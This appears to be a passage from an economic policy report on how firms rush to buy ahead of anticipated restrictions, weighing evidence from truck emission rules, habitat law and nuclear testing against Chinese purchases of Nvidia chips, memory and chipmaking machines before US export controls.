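However, a report by the consulting firm ERM (2022) for three environmental groups found no effect of the 2004, 2007, 2010 and 2014 standards on manufacturing jobs, and its production and sales results generally did not support a rush followed by a slump. The report compared heavy vehicles with cars and light trucks. ERM included medium-sized trucks, which could dilute a rush concentrated among the heaviest. Employment is also a weak test, since factories can meet a temporary surge with overtime. The evidence for a rush in 2006 is still stronger than the evidence that one preceded every standard.

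Even a large rush had mixed effects on pollution. In Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins' model, the extra trucks bought in the rush push down freight rates, so haulage firms scrap their oldest and dirtiest vehicles sooner. But because firms already have the extra trucks, they wait longer to buy cleaner ones. Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins could not predict which effect would be larger.

### Cleared land and hurried bomb tests

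Some early actions are harder to reverse than buying a truck. The US Endangered Species Act prohibits damaging the habitat of a listed species, even on private land. The red-cockaded woodpecker nests in old pine trees, so a landowner who cuts the trees while they are young can keep the bird away and avoid the restrictions.

Lueck and Michael (2003), in *Preemptive Habitat Destruction Under the Endangered Species Act*, examined more than 1,000 forest plots in North Carolina between 1984 and 1990. Owners whose land was closer to known woodpecker colonies were more likely to cut their trees, and they cut them younger. The study uses distance from the birds to measure the risk of regulation, so plots farther away show roughly what owners do when that risk is low.

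In a later paper, Lueck and Michael (2004) found little sign of such early cutting in the 1990s. They also found that protections for the northern spotted owl reduced logging in the national forests of the Pacific Northwest. A public agency does not lose the value of its own property when a species moves in, so it has less reason to clear the land first.

Officials can also start a rush by publishing a plan. List, Margolis and Osgood (2006), in *Is the Endangered Species Act Endangering Species?*, studied land in Arizona that the government proposed to protect as habitat for a rare owl. Development there happened about a year sooner than it otherwise would have. Land inside the proposed area also lost value when the government published the map, which suggests that owners took the threat of restrictions seriously. A year is a small change in a construction schedule, but a final rule that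 would have saved the habitat comes too late if the land has already been developed.

The dates are clear in the case of nuclear testing, but there is no economic estimate of how many tests would have taken place without the offer to suspend them. On 22 August 1958, President Eisenhower offered to suspend US tests for a year from 31 October, when talks with Britain and the Soviet Union were due to begin. The United States carried out 37 tests in Nevada between 12 September and 30 October. The Soviet Union also tested that autumn and did not finish until early November.

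Some of the 37 tests would presumably have been held in 1959 without the moratorium. Weapons designers can use test data for years, so testing early preserved much of the tests' value. But the pause lasted almost three years, until the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961. The United States had carried out about 30 tests in 1957, so the rush was little more than a normal year of testing. If testing would otherwise have continued at that pace, the moratorium prevented more tests than it brought forward.

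### When expectation slows investment

The same expected restriction can make some firms rush and others hold back. Suppose a factory costs $100 million and will earn $150 million over its life if no restriction comes, or $60 million if one does, and the two outcomes are equally likely. Building now earns $105 million on average, a gain of $5 million.

But suppose the government will decide within a year. A firm that waits can choose to build only if the news is good. Waiting gives it a 50% chance of gaining $50 million, which is worth $25 million on average, or about $23 million after a 10% discount for the delay. That is $18 million more than building now is worth, even though building now would be profitable. Economists call this the option value of waiting. This value disappears if the firm can sell the factory for what it cost, because the firm can then undo the investment if the news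 is bad.

If the firm is certain that a lasting restriction is coming, it decides not to build rather than waiting to see. Norman and Schlenker describe a model of this kind by Kellogg, in which oil demand grows until 2030 and then declines towards zero over 75 years. New wells take years to pay for themselves, so owners stop drilling them and some oil stays in the ground for good. But owners still extract nearly all the oil if 15% of demand remains after 75 years or if the decline takes a century.

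In a 2018 study, *Divestment prevails over the green paradox when anticipating strong future climate policies*, Bauer and colleagues used two computer models of the energy economy to compare two responses to an expected climate policy. Fuel owners could sell faster before it began, and investors could avoid building plants that it would make unprofitable. Across a wide range of policies, anticipation lowered emissions on balance before the policy began. Investors started to abandon coal power about ten years ahead, which outweighed the small increase in emissions from faster fuel sales, known as the green paradox. These results come from simulations that assume investors believe the policy will arrive.

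*The Macroeconomic Effects of Climate Policy Uncertainty* (Gavriilidis, Känzig and colleagues, 2026) tests for the effect of uncertainty in actual data. It uses an index built from the share of American newspaper articles that discuss uncertainty about climate policy. Uncertainty can rise because the economy is doing badly, so the researchers identified 146 events that changed it mainly for political or climate-related reasons, such as the failure of a bill. They then removed the effect of changes in how strict policy was likely to be.

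A 50% rise in the index, about the size of its increase over the 2016–2020 election cycle, lowered private investment by close to 2% and economic output by 0.5%. Listed companies cut research spending by 1.6%. Emissions did not change significantly at first and later fell with the economy, so the study found no green paradox for the country as a whole.

Gavriilidis and colleagues found that investment fell in most industries but rose for a time in mining, oil and gas extraction, and utilities. They suggest that firms in those industries hurried to start polluting projects before stricter rules arrived. The same firms made especially large cuts to research, which brings returns later. Norman and Schlenker cite related work by Merrill, who found that oil and gas firms sped up investment in wells when climate bills emerged from congressional committees.

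The uncertainty study removes changes in expected strictness, so its results show that doubt about the rules can reduce investment even when firms have no particular reason to expect stricter ones. They do not show how firms respond to a definite ban.

### Conditions that favour rushing or holding back

Whether a firm should hurry or wait can depend on whether early action is exempt from the restriction. In the factory example, suppose the rule will exempt every factory already standing. Building now would then earn $150 million whatever the government decides, a gain of $50 million, so the firm should hurry. Trucks bought in 2006 had this kind of exemption, but a coal plant that bought extra fuel in 1993 still had to meet the cap in 1995.

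An exemption also changes how an asset's lifespan affects its appeal to buyers. The longer an exempt truck lasts, the longer its owner can wait before having to buy a more expensive one, so a long life makes the purchase more attractive. A power station without an exemption is a worse investment if it lasts longer, because it spends more of its life under the restriction. An asset without an exemption can still be worth buying if the notice period is long enough for it to repay its cost before the restriction takes effect.

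People can benefit from rushing to beat a restriction only if they can keep the gains after it takes effect. For example, they can store coal, keep driving an old truck, or consult the results of a bomb test. Oil is different because its owners already have a stock underground, and they respond to a threatened restriction by extracting and selling it sooner. This lowers the price of oil, whereas a rush by buyers raises prices. AI chips are more like trucks than oil, because a chip keeps working after a ban on further sales and its maker has no fixed stock to sell off. The fossil fuel estimates are therefore of little use for predicting how many chips buyers will try to obtain.

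A data centre built to serve customers whom a rule may soon cut off is more like a power station, because its owner has to commit money for years and may lose much of the income if the rule doesn't exempt existing centres. The same expected restriction could therefore lead Chinese firms to buy chips early while foreign operators delay building centres to serve them.

Spare capacity limits the size of any rush. Before the 2007 engine standard, Work Truck noted that truck makers were busier than they had been before the previous standard, which could restrict how many extra trucks they built. Most coal plants had almost no room to generate more power, and drilling new oil wells takes time.

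These cases cannot show how much each condition contributes to a rush, because several conditions differ between them. The coal plants had long contracts, little spare capacity and no exemption for early purchases, and any one of these might have been enough to prevent a rush. The truck buyers had an exemption and a product they could use straight away.

However, a capacity shortage does not always prevent a rush by one group of buyers. A manufacturer with full order books can still move buyers who face a deadline ahead of everyone else. Total production then stays the same, but more of it goes to the buyers the restriction targets.

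## Nvidia chips bought before each round of controls

Chinese technology companies ordered billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips before the United States tightened its export controls in October 2023, and again before it tightened them in April 2025. Both times, the new controls took effect before most of the chips were delivered. In 2026 the US government allowed sales of a better chip, the H200, to China, but the Chinese government blocked most of the imports.

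Press reports on these episodes mostly describe orders and rely on unnamed people at the companies or their suppliers. Deliveries better show what the buyers gained by acting early, and Nvidia's accounts include some delivery figures.

### The A800 orders of 2023

By the summer of 2023, Chinese firms feared that a second rule would cover the A800, the chip Nvidia had slowed down for China after the first rule. In August the Financial Times reported that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered about $5 billion of Nvidia chips. According to Data Center Dynamics, $1 billion was for chips due that year, including about 100,000 A800s, and $4 billion was for chips due in 2024. ByteDance alone had ordered almost 70,000 A800s for 2024 for about $700 million, or $10,000 each. At that price, $4 billion would buy 400,000 A800s.

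Only a fifth of the money, then, was for chips due before the end of the year. An order for later delivery protects a buyer only if the chips arrive before the rule takes effect or the rule exempts existing orders. Some buyers may have counted on an exemption. Experts cited by Qian (2023), in *Web Giants Spend Big Each Year, Nvidia Says*, thought that new controls generally did not affect confirmed orders. Buyers who believed this would have considered ordering early nearly as good as already having the chips.

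Nvidia offered a more ordinary explanation, telling Qian that internet companies spend billions of dollars a year on data-centre equipment and often order many months ahead. The article's figures support this. China provided 20–25% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, which was $4.3 billion in the first quarter, so Chinese customers were already spending $0.9–1.1 billion a quarter. The $1 billion due in 2023 was about a normal quarter's purchases, and the $4 billion for 2024 was about a normal year's.

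The comparison isn't exact, because the orders came from four firms and the revenue came from all Chinese customers. The four were probably buying more than usual, but they had reasons unrelated to export controls. Chinese companies had launched dozens of language models that year and trained most of them on Nvidia chips. One developer told Qian that supply would stay tight for another year or two, which was reason enough to order early.

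On 17 October 2023, the US government announced its new rule, which covered the A800 and the faster H800 and was due to take effect 30 days later. *Nvidia wobbles on fear U.S. export rules could force it to cancel* (Lim, 2023) relays a Wall Street Journal report that the big Chinese firms' orders for 2024 exceeded $5 billion by then. Nvidia had completed its 2023 orders and was trying to deliver some of the 2024 ones before the deadline. But on 23 October, six days after the announcement, the government told the company that the rule applied immediately, as Fox Business reported in *Nvidia says US sped up export curbs on AI chips*.

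If the August figures were right, buyers received about $1 billion of the more than $6 billion in chips they had ordered, plus whatever Nvidia shipped in those six days.

On the day of the announcement, Nvidia (2023) told investors that it expected no meaningful near-term effect on its results, because demand was strong worldwide.

### The H20 orders of early 2025

Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, went on sale in the first half of 2024. It had about a tenth of the H100's computing power for training but was better suited to inference, which means running an already trained model. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent began preparing that year in case Washington restricted the H20 too, according to a Nikkei Asia article republished by KrASIA. They asked Nvidia for about a million chips in total, roughly a year's supply, as soon as possible and ideally by the end of May 2025. One source valued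 these rush orders at more than $12 billion.

The Information reported a larger total of at least $16 billion in H20 orders from Chinese companies in the first three months of 2025. Both figures include orders from ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, so adding them would count many orders twice. The Information also counted other companies, which may explain the difference.

On 9 April the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export the H20 to China. Nvidia (2025) reported the effects in its results for the quarter that ended on 27 April. The table converts Nvidia's figures into chips at $12,000 each. That price comes from analysts' estimates, cited in *Nvidia gets a boost from China's DeepSeek ahead of earnings* (Nolan, 2025), that Nvidia shipped about a million H20s in 2024 for around $12 billion.

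| Nvidia's H20 sales | Value | Chips at $12,000 each |
|---|---|---|
| Completed between 27 January and 9 April 2025 | $4.6 billion | 380,000 |
| Blocked between 9 and 27 April | $2.5 billion | 210,000 |
| Expected loss in the following quarter | $8.0 billion | 670,000 |
| Total | $15.1 billion | 1,260,000 |

The total is close to The Information's $16 billion, so orders on that scale are believable. But the chips that arrived were worth only 29% of that $16 billion, or 38% of Nikkei's $12 billion. Even these shares may be too high, because some of the chips must have filled orders placed in 2024.

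The licence requirement seems to have come just as deliveries were speeding up. Before 9 April, Nvidia sold about $450 million of H20s a week. The blocked $2.5 billion would have shipped in the two and a half weeks left in the quarter, at nearly $1 billion a week. Companies often ship more towards the end of a quarter, so that pace might not have lasted. If it had, another month of deliveries would almost have doubled the number of chips the buyers received.

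Nvidia lost far more than it did in 2023. It had built up H20 inventory for the buying rush, and when the rush ended, it could not easily sell the leftover chips elsewhere because it had designed them mainly for China. It took a $4.5 billion charge for surplus stock and for supplies it had already agreed to buy.

In August 2025 the government licensed some H20 sales again. The sales brought in only about $60 million, according to *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations* in Nvidia's annual report. That would buy about 5,000 chips, so almost all of the buyers' missed orders stayed unfilled.

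### Stockpiling and the demand that followed DeepSeek

Buyers had another reason besides fear of a ban to want H20s in early 2025. In January the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a cheap and capable model that other firms could run themselves. Tencent began building DeepSeek's technology into its WeChat app in February, and smaller companies in health care and education bought servers to run the models. Sources told Reuters that month that the boom in H20 orders was mainly due to DeepSeek and not to fear of regulation, as Nolan notes.

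Two months later, after the government imposed the licence requirement, Nikkei's sources gave the opposite emphasis. A Chinese technology executive said that every major company had been stockpiling H20s: "it wasn't banned at the time, and given its strong performance, why not?" An executive at a supplier to ByteDance and Alibaba said both clients were calm and had not changed their plans for new data centres.

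Neither group was neutral. In February, people in the industry had a reason to play down stockpiling, because talk of it might have encouraged Washington to act sooner. By April, they knew what had happened and could easily misremember having expected it.

The orders suggest a mixture of motives. The three big firms began preparing in 2024, before R1 existed. They also wanted a year's supply within months, whereas a firm that only needed more computing power would normally take delivery as its data centres became ready. But a million chips, a year's supply at the 2024 rate of use, would have lasted only six months if DeepSeek's popularity had doubled that rate.

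Deliveries make it possible to estimate how large the stockpile could have been. Nvidia shipped an average of about 19,000 H20s a week in 2024, and about 37,000 a week in the ten weeks before the licence requirement. At the earlier rate, buyers would have received around 200,000 chips in those weeks, so about 185,000 were extra. How many of these went into storage depends on how much the buyers' needs had grown:

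| Growth in need since 2024 | Chips left over by 9 April | How long they would last |
|---|---|---|
| None | 185,000 | Nearly 10 weeks |
| 50% | 85,000 | 3 weeks |
| 100% | None | – |

The H20 was on sale for only part of 2024, so its weekly average while available was higher than 19,000, and the true surplus was probably smaller than the table shows. But if firms had already begun to stockpile in 2024, that year's average overstates ordinary use, and the surplus may have been larger.

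There is good evidence that Chinese firms tried to stockpile H20s. The evidence that they had built a large reserve by April 2025 is much weaker, because most of the chips they ordered never arrived and growing demand could have absorbed the rest.

The H20 was also easier to replace than Nvidia's stronger chips. Eugene Lee, an engineer in Hong Kong, told Nikkei that Chinese chips or cloud services could partly replace it for running small and medium-sized models. Large models were harder to move to these alternatives, and many companies still trained theirs on H100s and H800s acquired earlier. The older chips may therefore have been the more valuable stock.

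### Buyers in other countries

Companies also had until 15 May to comply with the worldwide licensing system in January's AI Diffusion Rule. This gave buyers in countries such as Singapore four months to order Nvidia's best chips without a licence. Buyers in Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam had already needed licences for those chips since 2023.

The evidence that buyers hurried is weak. KrASIA reports that Singapore's share of Nvidia's revenue rose from 11.2% to 18% in a year, but that year ended on 26 January, less than two weeks after the rule came out. The figures are also based on where Nvidia sent the bill, and many customers use Singapore only to handle invoices. Products shipped there made up less than 2% of revenue.

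The next quarter, from late January to late April, fits the dates better. Nvidia's data-centre revenue rose by 10% to $39.1 billion. Third-country buyers may have contributed to this, but Nvidia was also bringing its new Blackwell systems into full production, which would have raised sales anyway. A rush by these buyers could even have left total revenue unchanged, because demand exceeded Nvidia's supply and chips for a buyer in Singapore might have come out of an American customer's allocation.

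Nikkei's sources said that Chinese companies were exploring overseas subsidiaries and partnerships with firms such as telecom operators. The article oversimplifies by describing Nvidia chips outside China as free of US export controls. The October 2023 rule also required a licence for sales to any company with a parent based in China, as Nvidia had told its investors. Sales to an overseas subsidiary would therefore have needed a licence, while a foreign partner could own the chips and rent them out.

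Nvidia's accounts suggest that Chinese companies made large purchases outside China. In the year to January 2025, customers headquartered in China spent $25.0 billion, according to Nvidia's *Segment Information*. Nvidia's sales to billing addresses in China came to only $17 billion, so at least $8 billion of those customers' purchases must have been billed elsewhere. These figures cover every kind of product, and nearly all the purchases came before the AI Diffusion Rule. They show that firms could buy abroad, but not whether any did so to beat the May deadline.

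A proper test would use monthly shipments by destination. If buyers were buying early because of the rule, shipments to the countries it would newly restrict should have grown faster between January and May than shipments to the close allies it largely exempted.

### The H200 and Beijing's limits

In late 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200, a far more capable chip than the H20, to approved Chinese customers, with the US government taking 25% of the revenue. American policy was loosening, and buyers now had to worry about a Chinese restriction instead.

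In January 2026 the Chinese government asked some technology companies to halt their H200 orders while it decided whether and on what conditions to allow the chips in. It wanted to discourage them from rushing to stockpile chips first, according to RTÉ's *China asks some tech firms to halt Nvidia orders*, citing The Information. Officials were also expected to make companies buy some Chinese chips.

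Beijing could do this because it had authority over the buyers. The United States has no such influence over Chinese buyers when it considers a new rule, so it can stop a rush only by restraining the sellers. The request is evidence that Chinese officials thought a rush was likely, but it does not show how large the rush would have been.

Few chips shipped over the next six months. In February, the US government licensed small quantities for particular customers. When Nvidia published its annual report, it had earned nothing from them and did not know whether China would let any in. Reuters reported in May that the US had approved sales to ten Chinese firms. In July, US official Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that very few chips had reached mainland China or Hong Kong (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*, 2026).

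The first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent followed in August. American licences reportedly allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, but most had to stay outside the mainland, according to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. Most were to stay in Hong Kong, which could not supply enough power to run them, as Tom's Hardware noted in *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*.

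By early November several large internet companies had obtained about 10,000 H200s each, while about 600,000 waited in Hong Kong, according to AsiaOne. The larger number comes from two unnamed people, but it is at least consistent with the rest of the story. If almost none had arrived by mid-July, sellers must have brought in about 37,000 a week since then, close to the rate of Nvidia's H20 deliveries in early 2025. Full allowances for six companies would also total 600,000.

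Chips stored in a Hong Kong warehouse are of no use to a company that needs them in a mainland data centre. But if Beijing changed its mind, all of them could cross the border quickly, even if Washington had by then stopped further sales. The Chinese government seemed unlikely to admit them all. In July, The Information reported that import approvals might total fewer than 200,000, a third of the number later waiting in Hong Kong. Officials wanted companies to use H200s for training and to prefer Chinese processors for inference.

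It is also unclear who had paid for the chips. They would be worth $15.6 billion at the $26,000 each that Epoch AI estimated for 2025. Nvidia's November forecast for the following quarter assumed no revenue from data-centre processors sold to China, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Either someone else, perhaps a server maker or distributor, had already bought the chips, or Nvidia did not expect to complete the sales that quarter.

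The shortage raised prices on the mainland. At the end of October, sellers were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. Small quantities of chips got through by indirect routes, so the import limits raised the potential profit for traders who could avoid them.

### Why orders overstate a stockpile

The gap between orders and deliveries is widest for a weaker product, Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics card. By October 2026 Chinese companies had ordered more than six million of these cards, including the three million for ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent. Nvidia could make at most three million for the whole world in 2027 and told partners they might receive only 5–10% of what they had requested, according to BNN Bloomberg's *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026).

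Later delivery estimates were no better. In November the buyers expected to receive about 1% of their orders within four months, and one major customer's internal forecast put total deliveries at 700,000 cards, or about 12%, by the end of 2027. Radar Digital's *Nvidia* (2026) takes these figures from a Bloomberg report. A Shenzhen-listed company that had agreed to buy 20,000 cards warned shareholders that the cards might arrive late or in smaller numbers.

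If every buyer expected to receive only 5–10% of its order and inflated its request to compensate, orders for six million cards would reflect a need for only 300,000 to 600,000. The real need is probably higher, because a company that orders too much may have to pay for cards it doesn't want if supply improves.

These orders also seem to be mostly an adjustment to restrictions already in force, rather than a response to fear of a future rule. Chinese firms had avoided a similar card, the RTX 6000D, in 2025 because they thought it too expensive for its performance. Kwon (2026) reports in *中 빅테크 "46조원어치 칩 달라"…주문 폭주에 엔비디아도 난감* that they changed their minds as the existing controls dragged on and computing power grew scarcer.

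Orders were misleading in other ways in the earlier episodes. Four-fifths of the orders reported in August 2023, by value, were for chips due in 2024, and most of those chips never arrived. News outlets can also exaggerate orders when they repeat another outlet's story. TechNode's summary of Nikkei's H20 story said the three firms had reportedly "secured" one million chips, although it added that delivery was unclear. Nvidia's accounts imply that all its Chinese customers together received about 380,000 that quarter.

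Deliveries also overstate a stockpile, because buyers start using many of the chips immediately and those chips aren't free to meet new needs. To measure how many extra chips advance notice gave buyers, a researcher would have to compare what they held on the date the restriction took effect with what they would have held if nobody had expected it.

Order figures can also understate purchases by leaving out chips bought through intermediaries or foreign partners. Large internet companies deal directly with Nvidia, and journalists can find people who know about their orders, but a few hundred servers bought through a reseller attract less attention.

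Nvidia's published totals are too broad to fill these gaps. Customers with headquarters in China spent $12.3 billion, $25.0 billion and $19.7 billion in the financial years that ended in January 2024, 2025 and 2026. The last year includes both the H20 rush and the nine months after it, when H20 sales almost stopped. Revenue from these customers fell by only a fifth that year, because H20s made up less than $5 billion of the $19.7 billion. The rest came from other products, including gaming cards and chips for data centres abroad.

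Monthly deliveries by chip and customer would show when a rush began and how many chips arrived before the controls took effect. Finding out how many of those chips were spare would also require the buyers' inventories or records of when they switched the servers on. Records for ByteDance or Tencent like those Carreras-Valle and Lee had for American importers would show whether the H20s that arrived in March 2025 were running DeepSeek's models in April or still in storage.

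## Memory chips and chipmaking machines bought before the deadline

Chinese firms received well under half of the H20 chips they rushed to order in 2025, but they did better with some other hardware. Huawei began stockpiling more than a year before the United States cut it off from its main chip manufacturer in 2020. Memory buyers had months of warning from leaks, then the four-week grace period of December 2024. Buyers of chipmaking machines had most of 2023 to stock up, while US allies negotiated and then introduced their own rules.

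### Huawei's 120 days in 2020

The US government put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019, which restricted what American suppliers could sell it. But Huawei designed many of its own processors, and the Taiwanese company TSMC, the world's largest contract chipmaker, manufactured them. On 15 May 2020 BIS extended the controls to chips that foreign factories made to Huawei's designs with American equipment. Press reports described a 120-day grace period ending on 14 September.

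The savings clause, printed in the Federal Register (2020), exempted a chip only if its production had started before 15 May and it shipped by 14 September. TSMC could therefore use the 120 days to finish chips it had already started, but not to fill new Huawei orders. TSMC's chairman told investors that the company had taken no new Huawei orders since 15 May, according to Caixin Global's *TSMC cuts off computer chip sales to Huawei under US sanctions* (2020).

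Huawei may have placed one large order just before the deadline. Asia Business Daily's *Huawei Focuses on Semiconductor Stockpiling During US Sanctions Grace Period* quotes a Chinese industry expert who thought Huawei had foreseen the rule and rushed to order about half a year's supply. But Chinascope's *Huawei Placed Emergency Order with TSMC* dates a $700 million order to 18 May, three days after the deadline, and cites sources in Japan who said TSMC had refused it.

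The half-year figure also looks too high. According to Zhu (2021), China provided 22% of TSMC's revenue in the last quarter of 2019, which comes to about $2.5 billion. At that rate, $700 million was less than a month's sales to all Chinese buyers, and Huawei was a very large customer. The order could have lasted six months only if it covered just a few types of chip.

Much of Huawei's stockpiling came earlier. Mayersen reports in *Huawei has spent billions on a two-year stockpile of American chips* that industry sources said the stockpiling began in late 2018. Huawei's inventories rose 73.4% in 2019, to 167.4 billion yuan, according to CnTechPost's *Huawei's inventory soars 73.4 percent to 167.4 billion yuan* (2020).

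Mayersen also reports that Huawei had spent over $23 billion on stocks of essential components. Huawei's whole inventory, at 167.4 billion yuan, was worth about that much, so the figure probably covers all of it, including unsold phones. Raw materials, which would include purchased chips, came to a little over $8 billion. The table shows how the inventory changed during 2020, using figures from Huawei's *Annual Report 2020*.

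| Billion yuan | End of 2019 | End of 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Raw materials | 58.5 | 89.2 |
| Unfinished products | 27.1 | 24.9 |
| Finished goods | 52.2 | 34.4 |
| Goods sent out and contract work | 20.5 | 12.5 |
| Other | 9.0 | 6.7 |
| Total | 167.4 | 167.7 |

Huawei's total inventory hardly changed, but its raw materials rose by half, or about $4.7 billion, and its finished goods fell by a third. The rise in raw materials probably understates how much Huawei had stockpiled by the deadline, because by the end of December the company had been drawing on its stock for three and a half months.

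How much of each chip Huawei received seems to have depended on how long TSMC had been making it. TSMC began making more of Huawei's 5G base station chips in late 2019 and shipped more than two million before the deadline, according to TechCentral's *Huawei outhustles Trump by stockpiling 5G chips* (2020). That was enough to keep supplying Chinese phone networks through at least 2021. Huawei's newest phone processor used a manufacturing process that TSMC only began using commercially in the third quarter of 2020. Huawei reportedly ordered 15 million of these processors and received about 8.8 million, a third-hand figure in PhoneArena's *U.S. export rule change puts TSMC and Huawei in a bind*.

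Barrett (2021), in *Huawei's plan to stockpile chips didn't pay off*, blames stockpiling for a 61.5% fall in Huawei's cash flow, to $5.4 billion, but the company's accounts suggest a more complicated explanation. Total inventory barely grew, while the amount Huawei owed its suppliers fell by 63 billion yuan (nearly $10 billion), more than the whole drop in cash flow. Huawei may have been paying for components it had bought in late 2019, or suppliers may have wanted their money sooner.

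Huawei also ended up with parts it could not use. It wrote down 11.3 billion yuan of inventory in 2020, three times as much as in 2019. Its provision for losses on supplier contracts rose from 4.5 to 15.4 billion yuan, because the contracts committed it to buying items it might no longer be able to use in products. A plausible reason for the unused parts is that some chips ran short before others, and Huawei can't sell a phone without a processor, even if it has the screen and cameras.

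After the deadline, China's share of TSMC's revenue fell to 6%. TSMC's total revenue that quarter was still 14% higher than a year earlier, so losing Huawei as a customer did the company little visible harm.

### High-bandwidth memory in 2024

By 2024 Huawei needed high-bandwidth memory (HBM) for its Ascend AI chips, and Chinese companies began buying it long before the US announced controls. Asia Business Daily's *Huawei, Baidu and Other Chinese Companies Stockpile Samsung Electronics HBM* cites an August 2024 Reuters story in which an unnamed source said Chinese companies had been stockpiling since early that year. China accounted for about 30% of Samsung's HBM revenue in the first half of 2024. The buyers ranged from Tencent to satellite manufacturers, and the source said it was hard to estimate how much they had stored.

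Fear of controls may not fully explain China's large share. An investment manager quoted in the same story said that American AI companies had already secured the other manufacturers' capacity, which pushed Chinese demand towards Samsung. Samsung had failed to get its memory into Western AI chips and needed customers.

Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, estimate that China obtained 13 million stacks from all suppliers and routes, including 11.4 million directly from Samsung. SemiAnalysis's figure of seven million Samsung stacks in the four weeks before the deadline would be more than 60% of Samsung's direct supply. Patel and colleagues do not explain how they counted the stacks, and their chart cites only SemiAnalysis itself.

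It is also unclear when the seven million stacks shipped. Patel and colleagues first place them in the one-month gap, then write that Samsung exported as much as it could "in that one quarter". If the other 4.4 million stacks all arrived earlier in 2024, shipping seven million in December would make that month's deliveries about 17 times the average of the previous 11 months. Spreading them over October, November and December would make monthly deliveries about five times the earlier average.

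A seventeenfold jump is possible only if Samsung had a large stock ready. Memory takes months to make, so Samsung could not have made millions of extra stacks from scratch in four weeks. It might have already had the stock because it had trouble selling to Western customers, or it might have built one on purpose once the controls looked likely.

Other publications that give the seven million figure do not confirm it independently. AI Frontiers repeats it and adds that Huawei and Baidu had stockpiled six million stacks from Samsung before the announcement. The two figures add up to 13 million, which is Patel and colleagues' total for all suppliers, so AI Frontiers seems to have credited Samsung with memory that came from elsewhere. South Korea's monthly export records or Samsung's own shipping data would be a better check.

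The evidence that the reserve was large is stronger than the evidence about when it arrived. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024. Even if each had used eight stacks, as the more advanced Ascend 910C does, Huawei would have needed only about 4.1 million. That would leave more than seven million of Samsung's stacks for storage or for other Chinese firms. This calculation also relies on SemiAnalysis's figures, but it does not depend on what happened in December.

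How much the four-week grace period added to the stockpile depends on when the chips shipped. If all seven million stacks shipped during the grace period, an immediate ban could have stopped them. If shipments were spread evenly over the quarter, an immediate ban would have stopped only about 2.3 million, because the rest would have shipped before the government announced anything. In that case, leaks would have added more to the stockpile than the official delay.

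Money was probably not much of an obstacle. AI Frontiers values the seven million stacks at over $1 billion. The three largest buyers of H20s alone had wanted to spend more than ten times that on Nvidia's chips. Huawei also had processors to pair with the memory. According to Patel and colleagues, it had obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend processor dies from TSMC, in violation of the export controls. Without them, much of the memory would have gone unused until SMIC could make more processors.

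In late 2024 and early 2025, several Taiwanese companies reportedly attached Samsung's memory loosely to very simple processors, so that the combination looked legal and buyers in China could remove the memory. SemiAnalysis thinks this trade has since stopped. Its total of 13 million stacks may include some of these, so advance buying may not explain quite all of China's supply.

### Chipmaking machines in 2023

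After restricting exports of American chipmaking machines in October 2022, the United States spent months persuading Japan and the Netherlands to follow. Japan's licensing rules took effect in July 2023 and the Dutch rules in September. The Dutch rules mattered most for ASML, which dominates the market for lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns onto wafers.

China imported almost $40 billion of chipmaking equipment in 2023, 14% more than the year before. *China races to buy chip-making equipment as US cracks down on exports* (Tsui, 2024) describes this as an attempt to buy before export controls tightened. But the extra $5 billion could also be ordinary growth, so the monthly figures are better evidence of stockpiling.

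In December 2023 China imported $1.1 billion of lithography machines from the Netherlands, almost 1,000% more than a year earlier, according to TrendForce's *China's Chip Equipment Imports Surge 14% to Nearly USD 40 Billion* (2024). The increase is so large partly because imports a year earlier were only about $100 million. The machines cost tens of millions of euros each, so a few dozen could make up the total. Even so, an economist quoted in the Centre for European Reform's *China's soaring Dutch imports signal stockpiling of ASML kit* thought the purchases were large enough to show up in total Dutch export figures.

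The surge came three months after the Dutch rules took effect because the Dutch government had licensed some shipments for 2023. The government partly revoked the licences for two advanced models around the new year, and ASML had already stopped some shipments at the US government's request. The important date for a Chinese buyer was therefore the day its own machine could no longer leave the Netherlands, and the buyer could not know that date for certain in advance.

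China's imports of chipmaking machines from all countries reached $4.3 billion in October 2023, up from $2.4 billion a year earlier. In *China sees surge in value of semiconductor-manufacturing equipment orders*, Cao links the increase to the American controls announced on 17 October. But suppliers usually need months to build and deliver such machines, so most of October's imports must have been ordered before the announcement. If fear of controls drove those orders, buyers were acting on an earlier expectation of them. The year-on-year comparison also exaggerates the increase, because the first American rule had disrupted sales in October 2022. Imports in October 2023 were nearly 80% higher than a year earlier, but only about 30% above the monthly average for 2023.

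### The expansion of older chip production

TrendForce argues that China bought the machines mainly to make more "mature" chips, which are older types made at 28 nanometres or above and used in products such as cars and appliances. China had 44 chip factories in operation and another 22 under construction. TrendForce expected 32 of China's factories to expand mature production by the end of 2024, raising the country's share of world capacity from 31% in 2023 to 39% by 2027. An expansion of that size would require many machines even if no one expected a ban.

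Timing can help distinguish stockpiling from planned expansion. Machines for an expansion should arrive as buildings become ready for them, while stockpiling should concentrate on machines about to be restricted. The December surge is good evidence of a rush because it came just before licences expired and involved the type of machine and the supplier country that the restrictions affected. But it added only about $1 billion, so most of the year's $40 billion could still have gone to planned expansion.

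Early buying may have exceeded the 14% increase, because earlier controls had already removed some demand. *Fab Whack-A-Mole* (Patel, Ontiveros and Kundojjala, 2024) quotes the finance chief of Lam Research, an American toolmaker, as saying that a large Chinese customer had disappeared in 2023 after restrictions hit it. Other buyers had to replace those lost sales before the total could grow. The report attributes a surge in toolmakers' sales to Chinese firms expecting the government to close gaps in the controls. Its publisher, SemiAnalysis, wants tighter controls, so its interpretation should be treated with some caution.

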